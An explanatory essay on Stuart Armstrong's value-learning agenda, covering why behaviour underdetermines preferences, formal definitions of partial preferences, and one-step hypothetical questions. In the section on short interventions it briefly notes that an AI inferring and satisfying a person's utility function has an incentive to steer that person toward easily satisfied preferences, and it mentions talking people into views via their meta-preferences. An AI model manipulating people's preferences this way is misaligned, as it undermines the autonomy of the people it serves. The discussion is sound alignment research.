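# Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals in Stuart Armstrong's research agenda

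## Why behaviour does not settle what a person prefers

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, so that programmers need not write it all down. In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for doing this for a single person at a single time. The agenda aims to produce a utility function, which gives every possible world (a complete history of the universe) a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. It would build this function from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are better-or-worse judgements that a person makes inside a small mental model of some situation, holding everything else constant. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. The agenda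 must first say what such judgements are and where to find them before anyone can combine them, including those that contradict each other, into the utility function. Armstrong gave this approach a "10+%" chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods.

Armstrong starts with what happens inside people's heads, even though their behaviour is much easier to observe, because of an impossibility result.

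### Planners and rewards

Most attempts to learn values from behaviour use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. A reward function scores actions and situations by how much the person wants them. The search needs some assumption about how competently the person pursues the reward, and researchers usually assume perfect competence, sometimes with random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, such as discounting the future inconsistently, overreacting to losses and planning only a few steps ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore asked whether an algorithm could learn a person's wants and their irrationality together.

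In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, a person's policy, π, is the rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If p is the person's planner and R is their reward function, then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, which is far more than any real observer would know, and ask which pairs (p, R) could have produced it.

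Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because for every such pair there is a planner that produces π from R. The planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives is one example.

A case with one situation and two actions shows how bad this problem is. Someone in a kitchen can make tea or coffee, and always makes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three degenerate pairs from any policy, and in this case the pairs are as follows.

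| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the planner arrives at tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Outputs tea whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower immediate reward |

All three pairs predict every cup correctly. But an assistant that accepted the greedy pair would make tea, one that accepted the anti-greedy pair would make coffee, and one that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to choose either drink. A more human explanation, such as that the person likes coffee slightly better but grabs the nearest tin, is one more pair, and the record of past cups does not favour it over the others.

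Preferring simple hypotheses, the usual way to choose among many, favours the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair that fits the person can be much simpler than the policy π, because one extra instruction (apply p to R) recovers π from the pair. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because they are hardly more complex than π. To write down the greedy one, take π, assign reward 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and add a short loop that finds the maximum. Simplicity also can't rule out negated pairs. For any pair (p, R), sensible or not, the pair (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour at nearly the same length, but describes a person who wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.

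A rigged programming language could break this argument, since one can always design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express steps like negation and maximisation briefly, which seems fair. A bigger gap is that they do not prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but conjecture it and argue for it informally. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about what counts as irrational, so any verdict adds information that the policy lacks. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument depends little on it, because even if the sensible pair turned out to be short, its negation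 would be about as short.

To limit how much harm a wrong guess can do, they would need a policy with low regret, which is the value a policy loses compared with the best available one. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy on any reward function. In the kitchen example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which results from serving a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that always makes tea could have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. An assistant that knew which planners are likely could do much better than this worst case, but it could not learn that from watching the person.

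Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. The observer needs what they call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* restates the result in several ways, including that programmers who fix a "bug" in a value-learning system are often putting in their own preferences.

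### Alice at the poker table

Armstrong admitted that talk of fully anti-rational agents feels abstract. Xavier O'Rourke devised a more realistic example about poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the one pair of cards that completes a straight flush. Bob has played the hand very confidently and has raised, and Alice must call or fold. She might expect to win because of the odds, or expect to lose because of Bob's confidence. She might want money, or she might want Bob, who should be more receptive to her advances if he wins.

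If Alice calls, she either wants money and expects to win, or wants Bob and expects to lose. If she folds, she either wants money and expects to lose, or wants Bob and expects to win. Her action rules out some combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't show what she believes or what she wants separately. Asking her may not help, since people have strong motives to lie about both poker and sex.

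In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about a "non-human Alice", Armstrong accepts that more observation would distinguish an ordinary person who wants money from an ordinary person who wants Bob. The evidence might be Alice's reaction to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after a peek at Bob's cards. But there is also a possible Alice who wants Bob and has a very strange planner, which makes her behave in every situation exactly like the person who wants money, so no observation can tell them apart. People rule out this Alice because she does not fit their picture of how humans work, and that picture is a normative assumption they bring to the evidence.

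A comment thread under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* gives a more everyday example. An alien that inferred what humans want from their choices might conclude that they do not want to be rich, because they pass up so many profitable trades. One commenter suggested pointing out a trade to someone and, if they took it, inferring that they had not noticed it before. But the commenter also conceded that working out what a person has noticed may be intractable. Extra data help only an observer who already has a decent model of human error.

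Armstrong calls inferring preferences from behaviour "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Humans read one another tolerably well, so they must share assumptions, and a machine could use them too. *Humans interpreting humans* makes one of these assumptions explicit by taking one person's model of another's preferences and rationality to be informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. The reason given is that people use much the same mental machinery to assess themselves and each other. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, nearly everyone, including that person, will agree that they are angry. A commenter there pointed out that this is little help to an outsider, to whom the same scene could be a joke, a piece of theatre or an act of war.

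### Looking inside the algorithm

A comment on the non-human Alice post pointed out a gap in the plan to borrow people's shared assumptions. Data on how people judge one another are data on human behaviour, so they are already part of the policy, and the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong's answer was to use information that is not in the policy: the internal structure of the algorithm that produces it.

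Armstrong illustrated the idea with a toy program that plays Alice's hand. The program first estimates her chance of winning:

P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

Here h₁ rates Alice's cards against a random hand, h₂ estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. The program calls if P_win is above 0.5; otherwise it folds. With a = 0, it uses only Bob's confidence, gets a low estimate and folds. If a is instead 1 and the inequality is reversed, so that the program calls only when P_win is below 0.5, it uses only the cards, gets a high estimate and still folds. The output is the same, but it is natural to describe the original program as folding to avoid a loss and the altered one as folding in order to lose.

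The two programs agree on this hand but not on every hand. If Alice has poor cards and Bob is confident, the altered program calls and the original folds. This makes the example weaker than the theorem, whose Alices act alike in every situation. The principle still applies, because two algorithms can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. An observer who can read the intermediate steps therefore has evidence that behaviour does not provide.

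Internal quantities such as h₂ have to be interpreted, because nothing in the code fixes what they represent. If Alice thought Bob was a habitual bluffer, for instance, she could treat his confidence as a sign of weak cards. Armstrong suggests checking whether the quantity behaves like an estimate, for instance whether it moves in the right direction after Bob shows his cards or rises when Alice's own cards improve. Even a perfect interpretation establishes only what the program computes, and calling the judgement inside it a preference is a further, normative assumption. The theorem still holds, but Armstrong gets round it by giving the observer extra information and an extra assumption.

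Human heads contain nothing as tidy as this program. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* Armstrong speaks of model fragments, passing thoughts such as "she's angry" or "I'm irrational around them" that a person calls to mind, uses and drops. Armstrong lists three routes to them:

- direct access to the internal model;
- regret and surprise, which reveal a mismatch between what the model predicted and what happened;
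- trusted statements, meaning things people say in circumstances where an observer may take them as roughly true reports of the model.

Only direct access goes beyond behaviour. Regret and sincere speech are outputs, so two algorithms with identical outputs would display the same regret and make the same confessions. Inferring preferences from either one requires first deciding which behaviour counts as regret and when people tell the truth. Armstrong acknowledges that such decisions come mostly from introspection. For example, most people would make the sensible but normative assumption that a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more honest than a precariously employed worker on stage in front of the whole office.

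### Can anyone identify a proto-preference?

In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where Armstrong still called the units to extract from the brain "proto-preferences", one commenter doubted that anybody could identify them. Armstrong had co-written a paper showing that preferences are not identifiable, and the commenter argued that if proto-preferences are just the preferences of the moment, the impossibility results apply to them "word-for-word". The commenter added that learning the procedure by which people infer each other's preferences would not help, because that procedure is no more identifiable than the preferences are. Armstrong conceded that extracting people's normative assumptions is no easier than extracting their proto-preferences, but denied that either task is insoluble.

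According to Armstrong, people often build partial models of real or hypothetical situations and label some actions or outcomes in them as better or worse than others. When pressed to define a proto-preference, he said it was such a model together with its label. Stated preferences, revealed preferences and brain scans are then only methods for finding proto-preferences. The definition is useful because it helps us tell when a method has stopped working, as when people have reason to lie.

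The commenter called this "usefully specific" but questioned whether it would work, since a person's models suit that person's senses, tools and surroundings, and an AI would have different ones. If someone's ideas about engineering are wrong, an AI that copies their models also copies the errors. Armstrong replied that the labels in a model stand for broad categories. Someone who thinks "if someone is drowning, I should help them" cares about the rescue, so an AI that has worked out what the words refer to could carry it out in ways the person never imagined. This reply depends heavily on symbol grounding, the problem of working out which features of the real world a person's inner concepts refer to.

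The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not extract such models within ten years. Armstrong had earlier claimed that neuroscience already had some relevance to the matter. He now admitted he had been "a bit glib" and said that reading models directly from the brain was, for the moment, at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

One of the commenter's objections remained unresolved. Calling a model or label a person's own already requires an assumption about which parts of the brain's activity belong to that person's preferences. Someone who models another person runs a rough copy of them, and the copy has its own models and labels. Armstrong answered a related point, saying that reflexes do not embody values but people's attitudes to their reflexes do count. He did not say how to exclude judgements that belong to the modelled person. In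 the poker example, suppose Alice wants only money and is trying to guess what Bob will do. Her model of Bob includes the judgement that it is better for Bob to win. That judgement is labelled and is part of one of Alice's models, and a machine that mistook it for her own would conclude that she wants to lose. The commenter still called this the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about.

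## Defining a partial preference: four formal versions

In Armstrong's agenda, the two situations that a partial preference compares differ along a single axis. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" gives both ends of the axis. The wish to avoid the alley gives only one end, and the listener has to supply the other, presumably a safer street. "This is much worse if there are witnesses around" compares an unnamed misfortune that people witness with the same misfortune unwitnessed. Many judgements leave out half of the comparison. For example, "Compliment your lover often", which Armstrong listed in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, rates an action against whatever people normally do.

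The informal definition leaves open what the two situations consist of, what has to stay the same between them, and how much better one is than the other. Armstrong tried to settle these points in four formal definitions. The first appeared by late January 2019 and the second on 19 March, before the agenda came out in June. The third followed on 29 July and the fourth on 12 September.

### The judgement function

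The first definition, in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, starts from a person's mental model, which contains variables such as who is dating whom. A description S restricts some of these variables and leaves the rest free. The person's judgement is a function J that takes two descriptions and returns a number. J(S, S′) is positive if the person thinks S is better than S′ and negative if they think it is worse. The size of the number is the weight, or strength, of the preference, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. J is antisymmetric, meaning swapping the descriptions only changes the sign, and it is defined only for pairs the person compares. A separate function, g, translates each description into the set of worlds that fit it, and finding g is the problem of symbol grounding.

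Armstrong's example is gossip about four friends, whom we can call Ann, Xander, Yusuf and Zoe. Six variables record whether each pair is sleeping together. Another twelve record what each friend believes about each pair among the other three, and their possible values are "sleeping together", "not sleeping together" and "don't know". Suppose Xander is sleeping with Yusuf, but Ann doesn't realise it and wrongly thinks Yusuf is sleeping with Zoe. This description, S, restricts four of the eighteen variables. Let S′ be the same description, except that Ann correctly believes Yusuf and Zoe are not sleeping together. Someone who values honesty might judge J(S, S′) = −1, because it is worse for Ann to believe something false. Then J(S′, S) = 1.

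This definition does not hold the rest of the world constant. S includes every state in which the gossip is true, whatever the values of the other fourteen variables, and S′ is just as broad. J ranks one set above the other without matching each state in S to its counterpart in S′.

A commenter under *One-step hypothetical preferences* objected that someone might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break antisymmetry. Armstrong replied that this is a conditional preference, one that depends on circumstances. The commenter had already seen that adding the day to the descriptions would fix the example, but worried that even such a simple preference had a hidden condition, and that an AI built on the formalism might miss others. The definition allows this change in preference because each J belongs to a model that the person uses at a particular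 moment. Today's J and tomorrow's J are different functions, and each can be antisymmetric.

Armstrong described a harder case in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. Someone wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but falsely believes today that they will still want apples, so today's judgement about tomorrow's fruit is wrong. Armstrong took this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period of time. In theory, a single moment could be enough if the person also had a meta-preference (a preference about which preferences to have or follow) for acting on their different tastes at different times.

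### Foreground and background

In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong settled on the word "partial" and put "everything else constant" into the definition itself. The variables that describe a world now fall into two groups. The foreground variables, Y, are the ones the person is thinking about, and the background variables, Z, are all the others. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and judges that

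(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z in Z.

Each world is therefore compared with another that has the same background. When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, the foreground might include tiredness, future health and how people will look at him if he runs. Or it might be a single variable, such as whether a monster with teeth is behind him. The background includes the GDP of Sweden, the number of malaria deaths and the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe.

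These things are irrelevant only within a normal range. For example, Voyager 2 would affect Armstrong's walking speed if it were about to land on his head. Z therefore contains only backgrounds the person would regard as ordinary. A commenter asked how this differed from drawing a diagram of the causes of a decision and calling everything else background. Armstrong answered that extreme background values can reverse the preference, for example if someone is filming the decision and others have bet billions on it.

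The normal range makes the definition much more believable, but it is also the easiest part to abuse. If Z is the set of backgrounds in which the judgement holds, every judgement is correct by definition. An observer needs an independent way to find the range, but Armstrong says that people's own sense of it is implicit, incomplete and often wrong. He argues that these errors needn't matter, since someone who is wrong about malaria deaths by a factor of a thousand can still decide how to get home. That argument works when neither the true value nor the mistaken one would affect the decision, but it doesn't help when a person has wrongly put something important in the background.

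Armstrong also required the two groups of variables to combine smoothly, so that small changes in Y and Z could move the world in any direction. One reader found a case where this rules out an obvious preference. Suppose the possible worlds form two Möbius bands, each made by giving a strip a half-twist and joining its ends, and every world on one band is better than every world on the other. Let the background be the circle that runs around the middle of a band. Because of the twist, the area around that circle is not a plain combination of a circle and a short line, so no choice of Y satisfies the requirement. The reader admitted that the example was artificial, but thought a definition meant for AI safety should not depend on the shape of the space of worlds.

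Armstrong dropped the definition because it could not express an ordinary kind of preference. Many people would agree that the more people smile, the better the world is. But a preference between y⁺ and y⁻ compares only two worlds for each background, so a single partial preference can rank three people smiling above two, or two above one, but not both.

### Preorders

In *Toy model piece #1*, Armstrong replaced the pair of values with a preorder, a relation ≤ between worlds that can be read as "is no better than". A preorder is reflexive, so every world is no better than itself. It is also transitive, so if w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃, then w₁ ≤ w₃. Let w(n, v) be a world with n people smiling and everything else given by v. The preference about smiling is then

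w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) if and only if v = v′ and n ≤ m.

For each v this gives a chain of worlds, ordered by the number of smiles. Worlds from different chains have different backgrounds, and the preference does not compare them.

Preorders also allow circular preferences. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Sydney is then at least as nice as Brisbane, Melbourne at least as nice as Sydney, and so on through Perth and Darwin back to Brisbane. By transitivity, each city is at least as nice as every other. Armstrong treats worlds as equivalent when each is at least as good as the other, so all the cities get the same utility. A preorder cannot express the person's actual view that each city is strictly nicer than the last, because w < w′ requires that w ≤ w′ holds and w′ ≤ w does not, and in a circle both hold.

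To turn a chain into a utility function, Armstrong spaces its worlds evenly around zero. If a chain has n + 1 worlds, numbered from k = 0 for the worst to k = n for the best, then

U(w_k) = 2k − n.

Ten worlds in order get −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. Any world that the preference does not rank gets 0.

Not every preorder splits into chains. For example, someone might prefer apples to both bananas and peaches but have no view on bananas against peaches. Armstrong's general method uses links, which are pairs of ranked worlds with nothing ranked between them. It makes the utility gaps across the links as equal as possible by minimising the sum of their squares. The gaps must add up to twice the number of links, and the utilities must add up to zero. The fruit example has two links, so each gap is 2, and apples get a utility of 4/3 while bananas and peaches get −2/3 each.

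In the comments on *Toy model piece #1*, readers found two problems with the spacing. One reader considered seven worlds with the preferences A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z, and no comparison between the two chains. The reader then added two near-copies of X that differ from it by the position of one atom and are very slightly worse, so that X″ < X′ < X.

| World | Utility before the copies | Utility after the copies |
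|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| X″ | | −4 |
| X′ | | −2 |
| X | −2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 4 |

Z was below D and is now above it, although neither world has changed. The ranking depends on how finely someone happens to divide the possibilities.

Armstrong replied that a partial preference represents a single mental model, in which all comparisons have the same weight. A very weak preference among the copies of X must therefore be a separate partial preference with a very low weight. The original seven worlds keep their utilities, and Z stays below D. The reader asked whether this only postponed the work until someone combined the preferences, and Armstrong agreed that it did.

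The reply creates a new problem if the first preference ranks only the original seven worlds. That preference doesn't include X′ and X″, so it gives them a utility of 0, while X gets −2. Adding the second preference with a small weight barely changes these values, so X ends up well below its near-copies even though the person slightly prefers it to both. Avoiding this would require the first preference to cover the copies too, and someone would then have to decide which tiny differences between worlds a mental model leaves out.

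Another reader pointed out that centring every chain on zero makes good and bad worlds look alike. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone has food, water and shelter, and might also prefer to be in a country with a good safety net if they lived in extreme poverty. These preferences apply to different worlds and produce separate chains, so the average comfortable world gets the same utility as the average desperate one. Armstrong's solution was to add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. This is reasonable, since each partial preference is only part of the total, but it relies on the person having made the comparison that connects the two chains.

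Armstrong always treated the preorder as provisional, and thought that finding a better model would require looking at how people actually model things. He said he replaced it because it allowed far too many kinds of structure and needed a complicated minimisation to produce a utility function.

### A map from better to worse

The fourth definition, in *Toy model piece #4*, goes back to comparing each world with a twin but lets the comparison repeat. A map l takes a world x to another world l(x), and the preference is that x is better than l(x) for every x in the map's domain. The map must be injective, so it never sends two different worlds to the same one.

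If the preference is for a chocolate ice cream over a kick in the groin, the map replaces the ice cream with a kick and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, so every chain contains two worlds. If the preference is that n + 1 people are better than n, the map removes one person. Applying it repeatedly gives a chain from some maximum population down to zero, so one simple rule can rank many worlds. If applying the map repeatedly leads back to the starting world, all the worlds in the cycle get the same utility, as before.

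The map also handles backgrounds that limit the foreground. Armstrong compares an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars. A population of 10²⁰ makes sense for the last but not for a village. The March definition seemed to require combining every population with every background, which is impossible. The map only needs to be defined for the worlds that exist.

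Armstrong normalises each chain so that its best and worst worlds differ by 1 in utility. In a chain of m worlds, applying the map n times lowers the utility by n/(m − 1). The ice cream and the kick form a chain of two worlds, so the ice cream is 1/(2 − 1) = 1 better. With populations from 0 to 10, a chain has eleven worlds, and a world of seven people is 3/10 better than a world of four.

The length of the chain still matters, because each step now counts for less in a longer chain. One more person adds 1/1,000 in a village with room for 1,000 people, but only a trillionth on an Earth with room for a trillion. The same judgement therefore makes an extra villager worth a billion times as much as an extra person on Earth, which few people who say "more people is better" can mean. Near-copies also still cause trouble, since putting X″ and X′ below X shrinks the gap between Y and Z from 1/2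 to 1/4. Armstrong offered this normalisation only provisionally, and did not think it could be extended to compare different chains once several preferences had to be combined.

One reader asked why Armstrong defined a partial preference with a map rather than as a preorder made of separate chains and cycles, which is equivalent. The answer was that the map is more intuitive and seems closer to what people have in their minds, but no evidence was given for this.

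Another reader asked how to represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. The preorder can represent both comparisons, but a map can send the apple world to only one other world. A map can easily represent the agenda's example of someone who would like to watch superhero films with Alan, would accept Beth and definitely doesn't want Carol, because it can send the Alan world to the Beth world and the Beth world to the Carol world. A reply suggested splitting the fruit preference in two, one for each comparison. The reader accepted that the original statement might have combined two preferences.

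Armstrong had drawn this distinction three days earlier in *Simple and composite partial preferences*. A simple partial preference involves one model and one comparison, such as "It's never worth sacrificing a human life to save a mere object". A composite one links several of these by reasoning. Someone deciding whether firefighters should risk their lives for a relic in Notre-Dame might weigh its history, the feelings of believers and the firefighters' youth, and the final answer would not be a partial preference. The fruit case is less clear, because a person who likes apples best may make two comparisons or just notice the apple. Which of these happens is a question about the person's thinking, but requiring the map to be injective presupposes an answer.

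### Weight and the number of comparisons

Splitting a preference can change the result. Armstrong originally planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function, multiply that function by the preference's weight and add up the results. *Toy model piece #5*, which came out on the same day as the map, explains why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with weight 1. If each comparison gives ½ to the winner and −½ to the loser, A gets 1 from two wins, and B gets 1 from three wins and a loss. They tie, even though the person directly prefers A to B. If B also beats another outcome, F, it overtakes A.

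Armstrong therefore changed the weight from points to add into a target for the gap between two outcomes' utilities. If no other preference involves those outcomes, the gap equals the weight. If preferences imply conflicting gaps, the method chooses the utilities that minimise the squared errors, with heavier preferences counting for more. In the example, A ends up 2/3 above B, and B 2/3 above C. The total gap of 4/3 is a compromise between the 2 implied by the two steps and the 1 implied by comparing A with C directly.

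This makes it safer to split the fruit preference. Under the old rule, two preferences of weight 1 would put apples 1.5 above each of the other fruits because apples are preferred in both, while under the new rule the gap is 1.

A weight now measures both how much better one outcome is and how important it is to get the ordering right. Armstrong says these could differ in other agents but generally seem to be the same thing in humans. That is probably true of ice cream and kicks, but less obviously true of someone who insists on one spelling while thinking it only slightly better than another.

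### Older work on "all else equal"

Armstrong suspected that others had already developed the idea and asked readers for search terms to find their work. The basic comparison is at least as old as Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). For von Wright, preferring p to q means preferring a change to "p and not q" over a change to "q and not p", with everything else the same. Armstrong's swap of an ice cream for a kick has the same form.

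One commenter under *Toy model piece #1* pointed to CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, which computer scientists developed to represent such statements. A CP-net has a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables a preference depends on. A table at each node ranks the variable's values for every setting of the variables it depends on, all else being equal. The fruit example, which was a problem for the judgement function, is easy to represent with an arrow from the day to the fruit and a table that puts apples first on weekdays and oranges first at weekends. Changing one variable at a time to a worse value produces a chain of worlds, much as Armstrong's map does. Armstrong noted the similarity in a footnote to the fourth definition. CP-nets handle conditions better than any of his four versions, but as the commenter noted, they do not produce a utility function, which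 Armstrong needs.

Another reader, commenting on *Partial preferences and models*, suggested the philosophical literature on ceteris paribus laws, such as the law that demand falls when prices rise, other things being equal. Philosophers have long worried that such laws are empty unless someone can say which other things must be equal. Armstrong's normal range has the same difficulty, though he at least ties the range to the person's background expectations.

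Armstrong's main addition to the older work is to look for preferences in a person's mental models, whereas von Wright and the designers of CP-nets take preference statements as given. Yet only the first two of his definitions include the mental model explicitly. The other two, the preorder and the map, rank whole universes, so using them requires first finding the judgement in a person's head and working out which worlds it is about.

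## One-step hypotheticals and how questions shape the answers

At any moment, a person is making hardly any of the judgements that Armstrong wants to collect. When he wrote *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he was thinking about how to get his idea across, not about his moral views, his safety or his taste in music, though he could have thought about any of these if someone had asked. He notes that the researcher Wei Dai made a similar point about translators, who can't access much of their knowledge by introspection until they have a sentence to translate.

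A utility function built only from the judgements a person is making right now would leave out nearly everything they care about, and watching them for another hour would add little. Armstrong therefore also includes the judgements they would make if prompted.

### Short interventions

A hypothetical is a short event that makes a person use a mental model and judge something inside it. It could be a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. Let H_t be the set of all such events that could happen to the person around time t. Armstrong defines a map, f, from each event in H_t to the model the person would then use and the judgement they would make in it. The map is counterfactual, since almost none of these events will happen, and an AI could only estimate it. Some moments are bad for reflection, so Armstrong lets the period around t last for, say, a week,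 and includes every such event that could occur in that week, provided it is the first to occur.

This proviso keeps the answers from affecting each other. Someone who has just said they would never eat a dog may answer differently when asked about eating a pig. In Armstrong's map, the answer about the pig comes from a person who has not heard the question about the dog.

The event must be short because questions can create preferences where none existed, and longer interactions can create more extreme ones. An AI that both infers a person's utility function and tries to satisfy it would also have a reason to steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong thinks there are other ways to remove that incentive, but even an honest questioner can sway people by talking for long enough. For example, "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a lengthy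 description of life there is not.

The person only has to think about the hypothetical, not answer it aloud, because a partial preference is part of their mental model. Someone who hears of a colleague's promotion and thinks "I wish that was me" has made the judgement, whatever they say to others. Lying therefore doesn't change which partial preferences a person has, but it can still make them harder for others to identify.

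Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A one-step hypothetical leaves the person as they are and gives them a new problem, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this "a minimum extrapolation". It avoids the need to decide what would make the person wiser, but it leaves their faults in place. Armstrong accepts that a bigot's utility function would be bigoted, although the method should remove or qualify preferences that depend on factual errors.

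### The price of a violin

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. In theory, the AI has the person's answers to many wordings of the question at many times of day. The prices vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. They differ clearly between morning, midday and evening, and according to whether the question accurately describes the violin as "handmade". There are fewer evening answers, and giving them extra weight to compensate raises the average a little. The AI could instead try to work out which time of day best represents the person, or whether they really value handmade things or just respond warmly to the word. Armstrong would use the person's meta-preferences to decide.

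In practice, the AI gets one answer, or perhaps two, before the questions change the person's attitude to the violin. It can still do better than a crude guess if it has seen how the person prices other things. Suppose they offer 7 for a "handmade" violin in the evening. If their evening prices are usually 1 above their average, and the word "handmade" usually adds another 1, correcting for both gives an estimate of 5. But the second correction is right only if the effect of the word is a bias. If the person really values handmade things, the estimate should be 6. The AI can't tell which is true from price data, so it faces a small version of the problem of separating planners from rewards.

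A reader asked why Armstrong treated the later answers as tainted rather than the first ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. This is a good objection, because preferring first reactions is itself a normative assumption, one that gives more weight to what people think before they have considered the matter. Someone could have a meta-preference for their considered opinions to count more, but under Armstrong's definition that meta-preference also has to show up in a quick reaction.

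### When a question starts a chain of reasoning

Some short questions get long answers. In Armstrong's Notre-Dame example, the question is whether it is better for ten firefighters to go in to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, given a 10% chance that all ten die.

He reasons that the relic is an important medieval object, though not part of the True Cross, and that millions of people might appreciate it. But he doesn't much miss historical objects that are already gone, and he reminds himself not to favour the status quo. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as roughly equal to one certain death. Because firefighters accept such risks, he doesn't give them the extra weight he would give innocent victims, but they are probably young and have many years to lose. He concludes that the relic is not worth saving, though he would change his mind if the risk were lower or the relic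 more valuable.

Armstrong counts most of these steps as partial preferences and some, such as the warning about the status quo, as meta-preferences, so the conclusion is a composite of both. Someone else might immediately think that "one life or ten lives are a cheap price to pay" for a relic that millions have worshipped, which would be a simple partial preference.

So the same question can produce a simple preference in one person and a composite one in another, and an AI can't tell which from a yes-or-no answer. Oddly, the snap verdict about the relic goes into the data whole, while the careful verdict goes in only as its parts. The AI may be able to reconstruct the careful verdict, but only if it has also captured the reasoning that connects the parts, which Armstrong treats as a partial meta-preference.

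### Conditional preferences and extreme cases

Meta-preferences can get around the limit on length. Someone might sincerely want to adopt any view for which they hear a convincing argument, and an AI could then talk them into almost anything with their prior consent. Meta-preferences can also depend on things other than arguments. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who would keep a belief despite strong evidence but would want to give it up if most of their social group did.

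Armstrong accepts conditional preferences only if a short stream of data can meet the condition and is unlikely to manipulate the person. He also gives them more weight if they fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be. Wanting to eat something different from this week's meals passes easily, but wanting to believe any long theory that sounds convincing does not. Armstrong suggests that the latter preference may cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing.

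The rules don't help people who are wrong about their own future tastes, like the person who expects to want apples tomorrow but will want oranges. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong calls this a "known problem" with one-step hypotheticals. A commenter there suspected that many people have a strong meta-preference for being able to follow their "illegible whims", which nobody had modelled well.

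One-step hypotheticals may also concern heaven and hell, or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong would give such judgements less weight because the usual associations between concepts no longer hold. For example, a conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense. The method's designers decide on this reduction, and may apply it even when the person is completely certain about hell. Other judgements about unfamiliar situations are mistaken, as when people imagine lasting satisfaction from a success they would soon get used to. Armstrong also suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value, so that an AI avoids them unless it has a good reason not to.

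This conflicts with one purpose of the hypotheticals. Armstrong values them because they get people to consider new problems, but the newer the problem, the less the answer should count. The Neanderthal question seems to be somewhere in between, and he gives no rule for how quickly an answer's weight should decrease as problems get newer.

### Averaging over many phrasings

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube in the blegg bin, but how strongly it prefers this depends on how the question is phrased. Each partial preference therefore has a mean weight and a standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. The robot also has composite preferences. When asked to compare a rube in the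 rube bin with a rube on the belt, it compares each with a rube on the floor.

The basic method uses only the means. Armstrong adds that the robot might have a meta-preference for reducing each weight by its standard deviation. A preference with a mean of 5 would then have a weight of 4 if its standard deviation were 1, but a weight of 1 if its standard deviation were 4.

Armstrong assumes that machine learning can group different phrasings of a question and discard unimportant differences, such as the robot's very slight preference for some floor tiles over others. He acknowledges that he added this noise himself and then declared that an algorithm would recognise it. This could be hard with people because, in the violin example, "handmade" might be noise or might be exactly what the person cares about.

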